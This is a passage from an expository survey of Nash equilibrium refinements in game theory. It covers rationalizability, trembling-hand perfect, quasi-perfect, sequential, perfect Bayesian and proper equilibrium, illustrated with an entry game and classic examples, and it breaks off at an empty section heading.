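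Bernheim also shows that players can end up with rationalizable strategies without reasoning about one another. If players in a finite game choose a best response in each period to what the others did in the last one, they eventually play only rationalizable strategies, but they may never reach an equilibrium. In the game with four strategies each, players who start at a₁ and b₁ move to a₃ and b₁, then a₃ and b₃, then a₁ and b₃, and back to the start.

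### Removing weakly dominated strategies

An incumbent who plans to fight has to be completely certain that the entrant will stay out. Bernheim found the same problem in a game suggested by Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the lower number wins 1 from the other, and neither wins anything if the numbers are equal. Naming 1 never does worse than naming any other number. Yet a player can justify naming 50 if he is certain the other will name 51, the other can justify 51 if he is certain of facing 52, and so on. Bernheim finds such certainty implausible, but he does not call the choice irrational, because a player who is certain of facing 51 does as well by naming 50 as by naming 1.

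One response is to delete weakly dominated strategies as well. Pearce's version, called cautious rationalizability, deletes strictly dominated strategies until none remain, then deletes all weakly dominated strategies in a single round, and repeats both steps until it can delete nothing more. Hillas and Kohlberg describe it in this form, which allows correlated beliefs. In the two-route entry game, the procedure deletes Route 1 first. Accommodate then weakly dominates Fight, so Fight is deleted next. With Fight gone, staying out gives the entrant 0 and Route 2 gives 6, so only Route 2 and Accommodate remain.

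This solves the entry game, but the method is unreliable. *Order Independence and Rationalizability* notes that in finite games, the order of deleting strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect which strategies survive. However, the order can matter when deleting weakly dominated strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg demonstrate the problem with this table.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
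| **C** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A weakly dominates both C and D. If we delete both at once, X becomes strictly better than Y and Z for the column player. Once we delete those, A is strictly better than B, so only A and X remain. If we instead delete only D, an even mixture of X and Y strictly dominates Z. After we delete Z, A weakly dominates B, so we delete B too. A and C now give the row player the same payoffs, and the process stops with A, C, X and Y.

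Hillas and Kohlberg see a reason to treat C and D differently. If A and X are the likely choices, the row player would lose nothing by playing C but would lose 1 by playing D. Deleting both together ignores that difference. They give A and X as the cautiously rationalizable strategies, but this overlooks mixing A and B. An even mixture gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three columns, compared with 0, 0 and 1 from D. D is therefore strictly dominated and is deleted before C, so Pearce's procedure leaves A, C, X and Y.

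Hillas and Kohlberg consider only one modest strengthening of rationalizability well motivated. It deletes all weakly dominated strategies once, at the start, and after that only strictly dominated ones. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, derive this procedure from small doubts about other players' payoffs. Players know their own payoffs, so each can avoid weakly dominated strategies. To delete more, they must predict which strategies the others will avoid. A small chance that an opponent has unusual payoffs can upset a prediction based on weak dominance, because even a tiny probability can break a tie, but it cannot overturn strict dominance, where one strategy is better by a definite amount.

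Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, derives the same procedure by assuming that players give every combination of the others' strategies some positive probability. A player with such beliefs never chooses a weakly dominated strategy, but can't be certain that the others will avoid one. Börgers therefore assumes only that the players' rationality and caution are approximately common knowledge.

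In the simple entry game with a single route, this procedure removes the empty threat. Fight is weakly dominated, so it is deleted in the first round, and entering is then strictly better than staying out. But in the two-route game, Fight is not weakly dominated at first, because it does better than Accommodate against Route 1. By the time Route 1 is deleted, the procedure no longer allows weak deletions, so Out, Route 2, Fight and Accommodate all survive again.

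The kind of doubt about payoffs that Dekel and Fudenberg study helps explain the result. Suppose the incumbent expects an ordinary entrant to stay out, but thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that this entrant has unusual payoffs and will take Route 1. If the entrant does enter, the incumbent will infer that it took Route 1, because the incumbent considered Route 2 even less likely. Fighting will then be the incumbent's best response.

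## What does the trembling-hand test add?

An incumbent who is certain that nobody will enter loses nothing by planning a foolish response to entry. In 1975 Selten removed that certainty by assuming that players occasionally make moves they did not intend, so every position in the game tree has some chance of being reached. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria that result as the chance of these mistakes shrinks to zero.

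### Selten's horse

Selten wrote *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* because some game trees have no proper subgames to which subgame perfection can apply. One of his examples, which Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce, is called Selten's horse because of the shape of its tree.

Player 1 chooses T or B. After T, player 3 moves. After B, player 2 chooses between L, which also passes the move to player 3, and R, which ends the game. Player 3 chooses U or D without knowing whether player 1 chose T or player 2 chose L.

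| Moves | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T, U** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **T, D** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **B, L, U** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **B, L, D** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **B, R** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(T, R, D) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 1 from B. Player 3 gets 2 and would get 0 from U. Player 2 never moves, so a different plan would not change player 2's payoff. But if player 2 did get to move and player 3 was going to choose D, player 2 would get 4 from L and only 1 from R. The plan to choose R is therefore foolish, yet player 1's choice of T depends on it, because player 1 would get 4 from B if player 2 chose L. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium, because a subgame that began with player 2's move would split player 3's information set.

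Suppose that player 1 intends T but chooses B one time in a hundred, and that player 3 intends D but chooses U equally often. When player 2 gets to move, L yields 4 × 0.99 = 3.96 on average and R yields 1, so player 2 should plan L. The advantage of L grows as slips become rarer, so (T, R, D) is not perfect.

(B, R, U) is also a Nash equilibrium, and it passes the test. Here player 3 moves only if somebody slips. D is better by 2 if player 1 slipped to T, and U is better by 1 if player 2 slipped to L. If slips to L are three times as likely as slips to T, and both are rare, U is player 3's best response.

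### Perturbed games and their limits

Selten's formal model, as van Damme describes it, gives each player a small probability ε of "momentary insanity" at each information set. In that event, some unspecified psychological mechanism picks the action, and it picks each available action c with a positive probability σ(c). A player who intends to choose c with probability s(c) therefore actually chooses it with probability

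(1 − ε)s(c) + εσ(c).

The values of ε and σ can differ between information sets, but the slips are independent of one another and of what the player intended. A perturbed game is the original game with a particular set of slips built in. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, every player's intentions are optimal given everyone's slips. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium of the original game if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games whose slips shrink to zero.

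One can also define perfect equilibrium without mentioning insanity. A set of strategies is ε-perfect if every strategy has positive probability and any strategy that is not a best response has probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of ε-perfect sets of strategies as ε goes to zero. A candidate passes the test if each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response against at least one sequence of slips that shrinks to zero.

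Selten proved that a perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. For any fixed slips, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the perturbed game has an equilibrium. If we pick one equilibrium from each of a series of perturbed games with slips that shrink towards zero, some of these equilibria must get closer and closer to a single set of strategies, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. That limit is a perfect equilibrium by definition, and it is a Nash equilibrium because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities.

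The slips cover only the actions in the tree, so they do nothing for a route that the incumbent had never thought of.

### The link with weak dominance

A perfect equilibrium of a payoff table never includes a weakly dominated strategy. Such a strategy does worse than the one that dominates it in at least one case and never does better. When the other players play all their strategies with positive probability, that case can occur, so the dominated strategy has a lower expected payoff. In the simple entry game, if an entrant who intends to stay out enters by mistake with probability ε, an incumbent who plans to fight loses 2ε on average. The incumbent does better to accommodate, however small ε is.

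With two players, the trembling-hand test rules out only equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. Van Damme proved that every other two-player equilibrium is a perfect equilibrium of the payoff table. If player 1's strategy is not weakly dominated, a separating-hyperplane theorem shows that it is a best response to some belief that gives all of player 2's strategies positive probability. It is also a best response to player 2's equilibrium strategy, so it is a best response to any mixture of that belief and the equilibrium strategy, including one that is almost entirely the equilibrium strategy. The small remainder represents player 2's slips. Player 1's slips, chosen in the same way, justify player 2's strategy.

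This construction can fail with three players, as the horse shows. R is not weakly dominated, because it is better than L if player 3 chooses U, and neither T nor D is weakly dominated either. Yet (T, R, D) is not perfect. Player 2 would have good reason to plan R if player 1's slips to B tended to coincide with player 3's slips to U, but Selten rules this out by assuming that slips are independent. Anyone who agrees with Aumann that a player may reasonably hold correlated beliefs about opponents can object to the test on these grounds.

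The two-player result also settles the two-route entry game. Fight is not weakly dominated there, so (Out, Fight) must be perfect. To see which slips support it, let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities that an entrant who intends to stay out slips onto Route 1 and Route 2. Fighting contributes −r₂ to the incumbent's expected payoff, and accommodating contributes r₂ − r₁. Fighting is a best response if

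r₁ ≥ 2r₂.

The empty threat therefore survives if the entrant is at least twice as likely to blunder onto Route 1 as onto Route 2.

### Slips in a plan and slips in a move

In the horse and the two-route game, each player moves at only one information set. When a player may have to move more than once, it matters whether the player mistakenly chooses a whole wrong plan or a single wrong move.

The difference appears when the entrant in the two-route game first decides whether to come in and then picks a route. If the entrant can slip into any complete plan, "enter by Route 1" may be twice as likely a mistake as "enter by Route 2". (Out, Fight) is then perfect as before, even though it is not subgame perfect in this tree. If the entrant instead slips separately at each decision, then after coming in by mistake it still intends to take Route 2 and would need a further slip to take Route 1.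 As slips become rarer, the incumbent becomes almost certain that an entrant took Route 2 and accommodates, so only (Route 2, Accommodate) is perfect.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) distinguish two explanations for an unexpected move. If a player has slipped into a wrong plan, "all bets are off" about what that player does next, but if the slip was in a single move, the others should still expect rational play. Selten chose slips in single moves. He analysed them with what he called the agent normal form, a payoff table that treats each information set as a separate player, or agent, with the same payoffs as the player it belongs to. Using this form ensures that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect. It also means that a player who has just blundered is no more likely to blunder at the next move, which is hard to believe after several blunders in a row.

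The two versions can disagree even when there is only one player. Ganzfried (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, works through an example that goes back to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. The player can choose Out and receive 1, or choose In and then pick G, which pays 1, or B, which pays 0. In followed by G pays 1, the most the player can get, so it passes the test when slips affect whole plans. But if the player may slip at the later decision and pick B with probability q, In is worth only 1 − q, which is less than Out pays whenever q is positive. With slips at each information set, the only perfect equilibrium is therefore to choose Out, with a plan to pick G if In happens by mistake.

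### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

Choosing Out looks prudent, but the same worry about one's own mistakes can lead to bad choices when there is an opponent. In an example of van Damme's, player 1 can keep a decision or pass it to player 2. Whoever has it chooses between a right action, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and a wrong one, which gives both players 0. Suppose player 1 expects to slip 2% of the time and expects player 2 to slip 1% of the time. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.99 from passing and 0.98 from keeping. If both probabilities shrink in the same proportion, passing stays better, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium in Selten's version. Yet passing is weakly dominated, because it may yield 0, while keeping the decision and choosing correctly guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1.

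Leading game theorists overlooked this for years. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote a 1995 article in which Mertens complains about a passage in a book by Harsanyi and Selten. The passage implied that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies, and it cited Kohlberg and Mertens in support. Mertens included himself in the criticism, remarking that "four different authors are involved, who should have known better".

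Van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium as a remedy in 1984. At each information set, a player allows for the opponents' past and future slips but assumes that their own later moves will go as planned. Player 1 in the example therefore keeps the decision. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also a perfect equilibrium of the payoff table, so it never includes a weakly dominated plan.

Mertens called the new concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection". His best argument uses a voting game, which Hillas and Kohlberg describe. Two players agree on what the right decision is and vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider, who doesn't learn whether the vote or the coin picked them. Each player gets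 10 from the right decision and at most 1 from the wrong one.

Voting for oneself and then deciding correctly is never worse than voting for the other player, and is sometimes better, so the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies has both players voting for themselves. But let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 would slip when deciding, and suppose that e₁ is at least as large as e₂. If player 2 votes for player 2, a vote by player 1 for player 1 leads to the coin toss and a wrong decision with probability (e₁ + e₂)/2, while a vote for player 2 leads to a wrong decision with probability e₂, which is no greater. If player 2 votes for player 1, a vote by player 1 for player 2 avoids the risk entirely. So player 1 votes for player 2. Since one player must be at least as error-prone as the other, no perfect equilibrium in Selten's version has both voting for themselves.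 In this game, no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect.

Blume and Meier object that quasi-perfect equilibrium goes wrong in the Out/In example. A player who ignores their own future slips is indifferent between Out and In, so In followed by G is quasi-perfect. They ask why anyone would risk a later mistake when the best payoff is available at once. In their own concept, each player allows for their own future slips but treats them as infinitely less likely than slips by the others. Formally, they hold the opponents' slips fixed while the player's own shrink to zero, and only then let the opponents' slips shrink. This selects Out in the one-player tree and keeping the decision in van Damme's example, and they prove that such an equilibrium always exists. The drawback is that players hold incompatible beliefs about who is likely to slip. In the voting game, each considers the other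 far more error-prone.

The strength of the objection depends on what a slip represents. If players sometimes press the wrong button, someone who can take 1 immediately should do so. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest another reading, in which slips represent a player's slight doubt about what the others will do. A player can have this doubt about the others without doubting their own plans, and then has no reason to avoid In. Van Damme's concept fits this reading well.

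In most games, the choice makes no difference. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, show that perfect equilibria, quasi-perfect equilibria and Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. The Out/In example depends on an exact tie. If Out's payoff were 1.01, everyone would choose it, and if it were 0.99, everyone would choose In once slips were rare enough. But some ties are natural, as in the voting game, where the right decision is worth the same whoever makes it.

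### Some trembles or all trembles

The slips that allow the empty threat to pass the test in the two-route game are not very plausible. Route 1 is strictly dominated, so an entrant should take particular care to avoid it, yet the incumbent has to consider it the more likely mistake. Without Route 1, Fight would be weakly dominated and (Out, Fight) would fail the test, so the threat passes only because of a route that no sensible entrant would take. Van Damme traces this complaint to Myerson, who responded by making mistakes much less likely when they reduce a player's payoff more. Harsanyi and Selten later proposed treating all mistakes as equally likely, which also eliminates (Out, Fight), because r₁ would then equal r₂.

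The definition allows such slips because an equilibrium has to survive only one sequence of them, which the theorist can choose. Okada (1981) introduced a stricter concept, strictly perfect equilibrium, which requires an equilibrium to survive every sequence. *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability* (Aliprantis and Topolyan, 2009) uses the same definition. It works well in the two-route game. (Out, Fight) fails whenever r₁ is less than 2r₂. (Route 2, Accommodate) survives because each firm would lose a definite amount by switching, so sufficiently small slips cannot change its best response.

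But some games have no strictly perfect equilibrium. Van Damme gives an example in which player 1 can either take 2 and leave or play matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and player 1 wins if the coins match. Player 1 should leave. Player 2 moves only if player 1 stays by mistake, and should then show tails if player 1 is more likely to have slipped to heads, and heads if the slip was more likely to tails. No plan is right for both kinds of slip, and choosing at random is a best response only when the two are equally likely. Dilmé (2023), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, notes that many games of interest have no strictly perfect equilibria, even without special ties between payoffs.

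Kohlberg and Mertens responded in 1986 by letting a solution be a set of equilibria. Every slightly perturbed game must have an equilibrium close to some member of the set. In van Damme's example, the set can include one equilibrium in which player 2 plans heads and another in which player 2 plans tails. Player 1 leaves with a payoff of 2 in both. Van Damme sees no harm in leaving player 2's plan open, since the theory has no account of how player 1 came to make the mistake of not leaving.

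Dilmé keeps the requirement that a solution survive all small slips but relaxes two others. The solution is an outcome, meaning the probabilities of the ways the game can end, and players only have to choose almost optimally. Dilmé proves that every finite game has at least one such outcome. In the two-route game, the outcome in which the entrant stays out does not qualify. If slips onto the two routes are equally likely, an incumbent who sees an entry gets −1/2 on average from fighting and 0 from accommodating. That difference does not shrink as the slips become rarer, so fighting is never almost optimal.

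## What should a player believe after an unexpected move?

Selten made every position in a game reachable by assuming that players can make any move by mistake. Kreps and Wilson instead asked what a player should believe on reaching a position that had zero probability. In the two-route entry game, if someone enters when the incumbent was certain that nobody would, the incumbent cannot use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The incumbent must still decide whether to fight or accommodate, and to do so it needs some belief about which route the entrant took.

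### Strategies together with beliefs

Kreps and Wilson describe a solution as an assessment, a pair (σ, μ). σ contains a strategy for each player, and together these strategies specify the probability of every action at every information set. μ is a system of beliefs that gives a probability μ(x) to each position x in each information set h. The probabilities within each information set add up to 1.

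A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that meets two conditions. The first is sequential rationality, which means that at every information set, the player's strategy is optimal from there on, given the player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. Write Uᵢ(σ | h, μ) for player i's expected payoff from h onwards. Then for every information set h of every player i, and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

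Uᵢ(σ | h, μ) ≥ Uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h, μ).

Nash's inequality makes this comparison only at the start of the game.

The second condition is consistency. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every available action a positive probability. When all players use fully mixed strategies, play can reach every information set, so Bayes' rule always works:

μ(x) = P(x | σ) / P(h | σ).

An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if there is a sequence of fully mixed strategies σ¹, σ², … whose Bayesian beliefs μ¹, μ², … satisfy

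(σᵏ, μᵏ) → (σ, μ) as k → ∞.

The players' beliefs are close to those they would hold if everyone almost always followed the equilibrium but occasionally slipped. The slips only determine these beliefs, so the strategies do not have to be optimal against opponents who slip.

In Selten's horse, sequential rationality alone rules out (T, R, D), because player 2's information set has a single position, where L is the better choice. The profile (B, R, U) passes because U is optimal if player 3 believes the probability that player 1 chose T is at most 1/3, and slips can produce such a belief.

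### The belief behind the threat

Let m be the probability that the incumbent gives to Route 1 after seeing entry. Its expected payoffs are

Fight: 0 × m + (−1)(1 − m) = m − 1

Accommodate: (−1)m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 − 2m.

Fighting is optimal when m − 1 ≥ 1 − 2m, which means m ≥ 2/3.

Consistency allows the incumbent to hold such a belief. Suppose the entrant stays out with probability 1 − ε, takes Route 1 with probability mε and takes Route 2 with probability (1 − m)ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Route 1 given entry is then exactly m, however small ε is. For m = 1, Routes 1 and 2 can instead have probabilities ε and ε², so that the probability of Route 1 given entry approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. (Out, Fight) is therefore a sequential equilibrium with any m from 2/3 to 1.

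If the incumbent would fight with a probability of at least 6/7 but less than 1, the entrant still stays out. The incumbent mixes only if it is indifferent between fighting and accommodating, so m must equal 2/3. In the only remaining equilibrium, the entrant takes Route 2, Bayes' rule gives m = 0, and the incumbent accommodates. Sequential equilibrium therefore rules out none of the Nash equilibria of the two-route game.

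The belief that supports the threat is as strange as the slips that support it in Selten's test, since Route 1 is strictly dominated. Consistency requires only that some pattern of slips could lead to this belief. Forward induction also requires considering which deviation would make sense for the entrant.

Sequential equilibrium does rule out a threat that no belief can justify. Suppose fighting an entrant on Route 1 gave the incumbent −2 instead of 0. Accommodating would then be better for the incumbent on both routes, so (Out, Fight) would not be a sequential equilibrium for any value of m. Subgame perfection would still allow it, because the tree would have no proper subgame.

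### The same surprise, the same explanation

Van Damme describes two aims behind consistency. Players should use Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and a player who has essentially the same information at two information sets should hold the same beliefs at both. For example, suppose the incumbent learns whether it is raining before it responds to entry, but the entrant chose without knowing the weather. The incumbent has one information set for entry in the rain and another for entry in dry weather. The entrant's slips cannot depend on weather it did not observe, so m must be the same at both. If the entrant stays out in equilibrium, Bayes' rule on the path would not require this, because play reaches neither information set.

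Consistency also requires different players to explain a surprise in the same way. If two incumbents both see the entry but not the route, their beliefs are limits of the same ratio of slips, so they must agree on m. This rules out one incumbent fighting because it suspects Route 1 while the other accommodates because it is sure of Route 2. The requirement is strong, because the entrant's behaviour has given them no reason to agree.

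Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* describes consistency without using sequences of slips. AGM is a theory of how people should revise their beliefs when they learn something that contradicts those beliefs. Applied to games, it implies that all positions can be ranked by plausibility using whole numbers, with 0 for what everyone expected. After a surprise, a player considers possible only the positions with the lowest number among those that fit what they have seen.

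Bonanno shows that a ranking must meet four conditions to match a consistent assessment. All players must share the ranking. A further move must never make a position more plausible. At each information set, at least one action must leave the rank unchanged, and the same actions must do so at every position in the set. It must also be possible to number the ranks so that each other action adds the same amount at every position in the set. In the two-route game, Out could have rank 0, Route 1 rank 1 and Route 2 rank 2. After entry, the incumbent would then be certain that the entrant took Route 1. Reversing the ranks of the two routes would make the incumbent certain of Route 2, which the theory also allows.

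### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Economists who apply game theory rarely use sequential equilibrium in full. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives several reasons. Finding suitable sequences of slips can take a lot of work, and some economists want to allow more beliefs. The definition also doesn't cover games with infinitely many actions, such as those where a firm can set any price.

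They usually turn to perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead. This is also an assessment with sequentially rational strategies, but it restricts beliefs without referring to slips. The restrictions vary between works, and Milchtaich calls the concept "somewhat nebulous". The most permissive version, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path and allows any belief elsewhere.

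An equilibrium that satisfies the weak version may not even be subgame perfect. In the earlier tree, the entrant first decides whether to come in and then picks a route, while the incumbent sees only the entry. Suppose the entrant stays out but plans to take Route 2 if it ever comes in, and the incumbent would respond to entry by fighting, certain that the entrant had taken Route 1. Each plan is optimal given the beliefs. Entry is off the path, so the weak version allows the incumbent's belief even though that belief contradicts the entrant's strategy. Consistency requires m to be 0 because slips occur separately at each decision, so it rules out the threat here, as trembling-hand perfection does.

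Sequential equilibrium, like subgame perfection, therefore excludes the empty threat in this tree but not in the one-step version. Hillas and Kohlberg give a similar pair of trees and regard the two as strategically identical.

Watson gives another example of a belief that the weak version allows. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who does not know the state chooses a test, and a receiver sees the test and its result. The receiver then picks action 0 or action 1. Action 0 gives the receiver a payoff of 0, and action 1 gives a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants the receiver to pick action 1.

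One possible test always reads 1 in state 1 and reads 1 half the time in state 0. After a reading of 1, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3,

so the receiver is just willing to take action 1. The test reads 1 with probability 3/4, whereas a fully accurate test would do so only half the time. Yet there is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the sender chooses the fully accurate test. If the sender switched to the first test and it read 1, the receiver would become certain that the state was 0. The receiver would be drawing a conclusion about the state from a choice made by someone who knew nothing about it.

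Consistency rules out this belief, because slips by an uninformed sender are equally likely in both states. The probability after a reading of 1 therefore stays at 2/3. With a slightly more accurate test, the receiver would strictly prefer action 1 after that reading, so the sender can do better with such a test than with a fully accurate one. Watson notes that if the sender chooses from a finite list of tests, sequential equilibrium predicts a choice close to the first test.

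Stricter versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium are meant to exclude such beliefs without using slips. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proposed a widely used version in 1991 for games in which players have independent private information and see one another's actions. In their version, a player's action can change what others believe about that player's private information, but not what they believe about anyone else's.

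Watson proposes a more general condition called plain consistency. If a player regards two parts of the strategies as independent, and an unexpected move contradicts the player's belief about only one of them, the player should still use Bayes' rule for the other. In the two-step entry game, entry contradicts the incumbent's belief about the first decision but gives it no new information about the second, so the incumbent should still expect Route 2. Consistency gives the same answer, but plain consistency is much easier to check.

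### Is consistency a natural requirement?

Sequential rationality is easy to interpret, but Hillas and Kohlberg find consistency "somewhat less natural", and Bonanno calls it "purely technical". Kreps and Wilson tried to give consistency a simpler meaning by claiming that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent. This means that a surprised player can find a single alternative conjecture about everyone's strategies that explains how play reached the information set, and the player's beliefs follow from that conjecture by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that the claim was false.

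A consistent belief does not always come from a single conjecture. For example, a buyer expects deliveries from two suppliers who act independently, and learns only that at least one did not deliver. If each fails with probability ε, the chance that exactly one fails is 2ε(1 − ε), and the chance that both fail is ε². As ε shrinks, the buyer becomes certain that only one failed and thinks it equally likely to be either. No single conjecture produces this consistent belief, because a conjecture that gives each supplier some chance of being the only one to fail must also give some chance to both failing.

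The buyer's belief is sensible, so the example seems to count against structural consistency at least as much as against consistency. But it still removes the justification that Kreps and Wilson had offered for consistency. Hillas and Kohlberg point to a later defence by Kohlberg and Philip Reny, who in 1994 derived consistency from the idea that watching an identical game elsewhere would not change a player's view of how people play the game.

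Kreps and Ramey also questioned sequential rationality. Under it, a player who sees an unexpected move revises beliefs about what has already happened but still expects everyone to follow the equilibrium from then on. A player who has just seen the theory fail might reasonably trust its predictions about future play less.

Infinite sequences are a smaller problem. Graf, Engesser and Nebel show in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* that a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities can express both of Kreps and Wilson's conditions.

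### How close is it to trembling-hand perfection?

Every perfect equilibrium is the strategy part of a sequential equilibrium. The slips that support it also generate beliefs, and one can choose a sequence of slips along which those beliefs converge. The strategies are optimal against each set of slips in the sequence, and expected payoffs vary continuously, so the strategies are still optimal in the limit.

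A sequential equilibrium may not be perfect, because sequential equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal only in the limit. In Nash's example of instability, two players each get 1 if both pick their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second strategy is a Nash equilibrium. It is also sequential, because the players choose simultaneously and so there are no unreached information sets. It is not perfect, because it uses weakly dominated strategies.

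The two concepts differ here only because of an exact tie. Suppose each player gets δ, rather than 0, when both pick the second strategy. If δ is positive, switching alone lowers a player's payoff, even when slips are possible but rare enough, so the equilibrium is both sequential and perfect. If δ is negative, each player would rather switch, so the pair is not even a Nash equilibrium.

*The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Blume and Zame, 1989) uses a characterisation from Kreps and Wilson that explains the role of such ties. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games whose payoffs stay fixed. For a sequential equilibrium, the payoffs may also vary slightly, as long as they converge to the true ones. In Nash's example, a small positive δ that shrinks more slowly than the chance of a slip is enough.

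For almost all payoffs, this extra freedom makes no difference. "Almost all" means that for any given tree, the exceptions have a lower dimension than the set of possible payoffs, as a line does in a plane. Kreps and Wilson showed that outside these exceptions, all sequential equilibrium outcomes and almost all sequential equilibrium strategies are also perfect. Blume and Zame proved that for almost all payoffs, the sets of sequential and perfect equilibrium strategies are identical.

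Their proof uses the fact that polynomial equations and inequalities can define the sets of perfect and sequential equilibria. Suppose every game in some region of payoffs had a sequential equilibrium that was not perfect. Because of the polynomial structure, one could choose such an equilibrium for each game in part of the region so that it varied continuously with the payoffs and stayed at least a fixed distance from all equilibria of the same game with small slips. But each sequential equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with small slips in games with nearby payoffs, and by continuity, these would eventually come closer than that distance to the equilibria chosen for those nearby games.

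Pimienta and Shen adapted this method to quasi-perfect equilibrium. Their result also implies that for almost all payoffs, a perfect equilibrium of the tree is perfect in the payoff table, so it contains no weakly dominated strategies. *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* (Luo, Qian and Sun, 2020) extended Blume and Zame's result to behaviour that need not form an equilibrium.

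The empty threat in the two-route game does not depend on an exceptional tie in the payoffs. The incumbent gets 2 from both of its plans when the entrant stays out because those two cells of the table describe the same endpoint of the game tree. If the incumbent's belief is m = 0.9, for example, it strictly prefers to fight, and the entrant strictly prefers to stay out. (Out, Fight) would therefore remain both sequential and perfect if the payoffs changed slightly.

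## What if costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones?

The empty threat in the two-route entry game survives because the incumbent may believe that the entrant's worst mistake is its most likely one. Proper equilibrium rules out such beliefs. It keeps Selten's trembles but makes a mistake far less likely if it lowers the player's payoff more. The reasoning, as van Damme (1991) explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, is that players try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes and so make them less often.

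Myerson (1978) gave proper equilibrium its present meaning in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. In a 1974 student paper, he had used the name for a concept close to trembling-hand perfection, which he had worked out independently of Selten. He later published the student paper in *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium* (1996).

### The definition

Let σ be a combination of fully mixed strategies. It is ε-proper if, for every player i and any two of that player's pure strategies a and b,

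uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ) implies σᵢ(a) ≤ ε σᵢ(b).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper combinations as ε goes to zero.

If ε is one in a thousand, a player uses the second-best strategy at most a thousandth as often as the best one, and the third-best at most a thousandth as often as the second-best. Selten's test requires only that each inferior strategy have a probability of at most ε, no matter how it ranks among the others. Every proper equilibrium is therefore perfect, but some perfect equilibria are not proper.

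Every finite game has a proper equilibrium. For any given ε and any given strategies of the other players, a player can meet the condition by ranking strategies by expected payoff and giving them probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on. The mixed strategies that meet the condition form a convex set, because the condition consists of linear inequalities, and this set varies with the other players' strategies in the way that Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. The theorem also needs a closed set of strategies, so the proof gives every probability a small positive minimum. It follows that some combination of strategies meets the condition for all players at once. As ε shrinks to zero, a sequence of such combinations has a limit, as in Selten's proof, and that limit is a proper equilibrium.

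### Myerson's table

Myerson's example is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **B** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The Nash equilibria are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R), because neither player can gain by deviating alone. A player who deviates from (T, L) gets 0 or −9 instead of 1. Deviating from (M, C) yields 0 or −7 instead of 0, and deviating from (B, R) yields −7 or −9 instead of −7.

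(B, R) is not perfect, because M weakly dominates B. M does better than B against L and C and equally well against R. (M, C) is perfect. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, shows this by supposing that each player slips to each of the other two strategies with probability ε. The row player then expects −8ε from T, −7ε from M and −7 − 2ε from B, so M is best. T gains 1 if the column player slips to L, but it loses more than M if the slip is to R.

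More generally, let l and r be the probabilities of slips to L and R. T yields l − 9r and M yields −7r, so M is at least as good as T when r ≥ l/2. Near (M, C), the column player loses about 7 by slipping to R and almost nothing by slipping to L. In an ε-proper combination, r is therefore at most εl, which makes T better than M when ε is small. The row player would then almost never choose M, so (M, C) is not proper. (T, L) is proper because each player would lose at least 1 by switching, and rare slips don't change that. It is the only proper equilibrium.

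Deleting the weakly dominated strategies B and R leaves Nash's own example of instability, in which (M, C) is not perfect. Adding them back makes (M, C) perfect, even though neither player has any reason to choose them. Myerson wanted a concept without this flaw.

### The entry game with ordered mistakes

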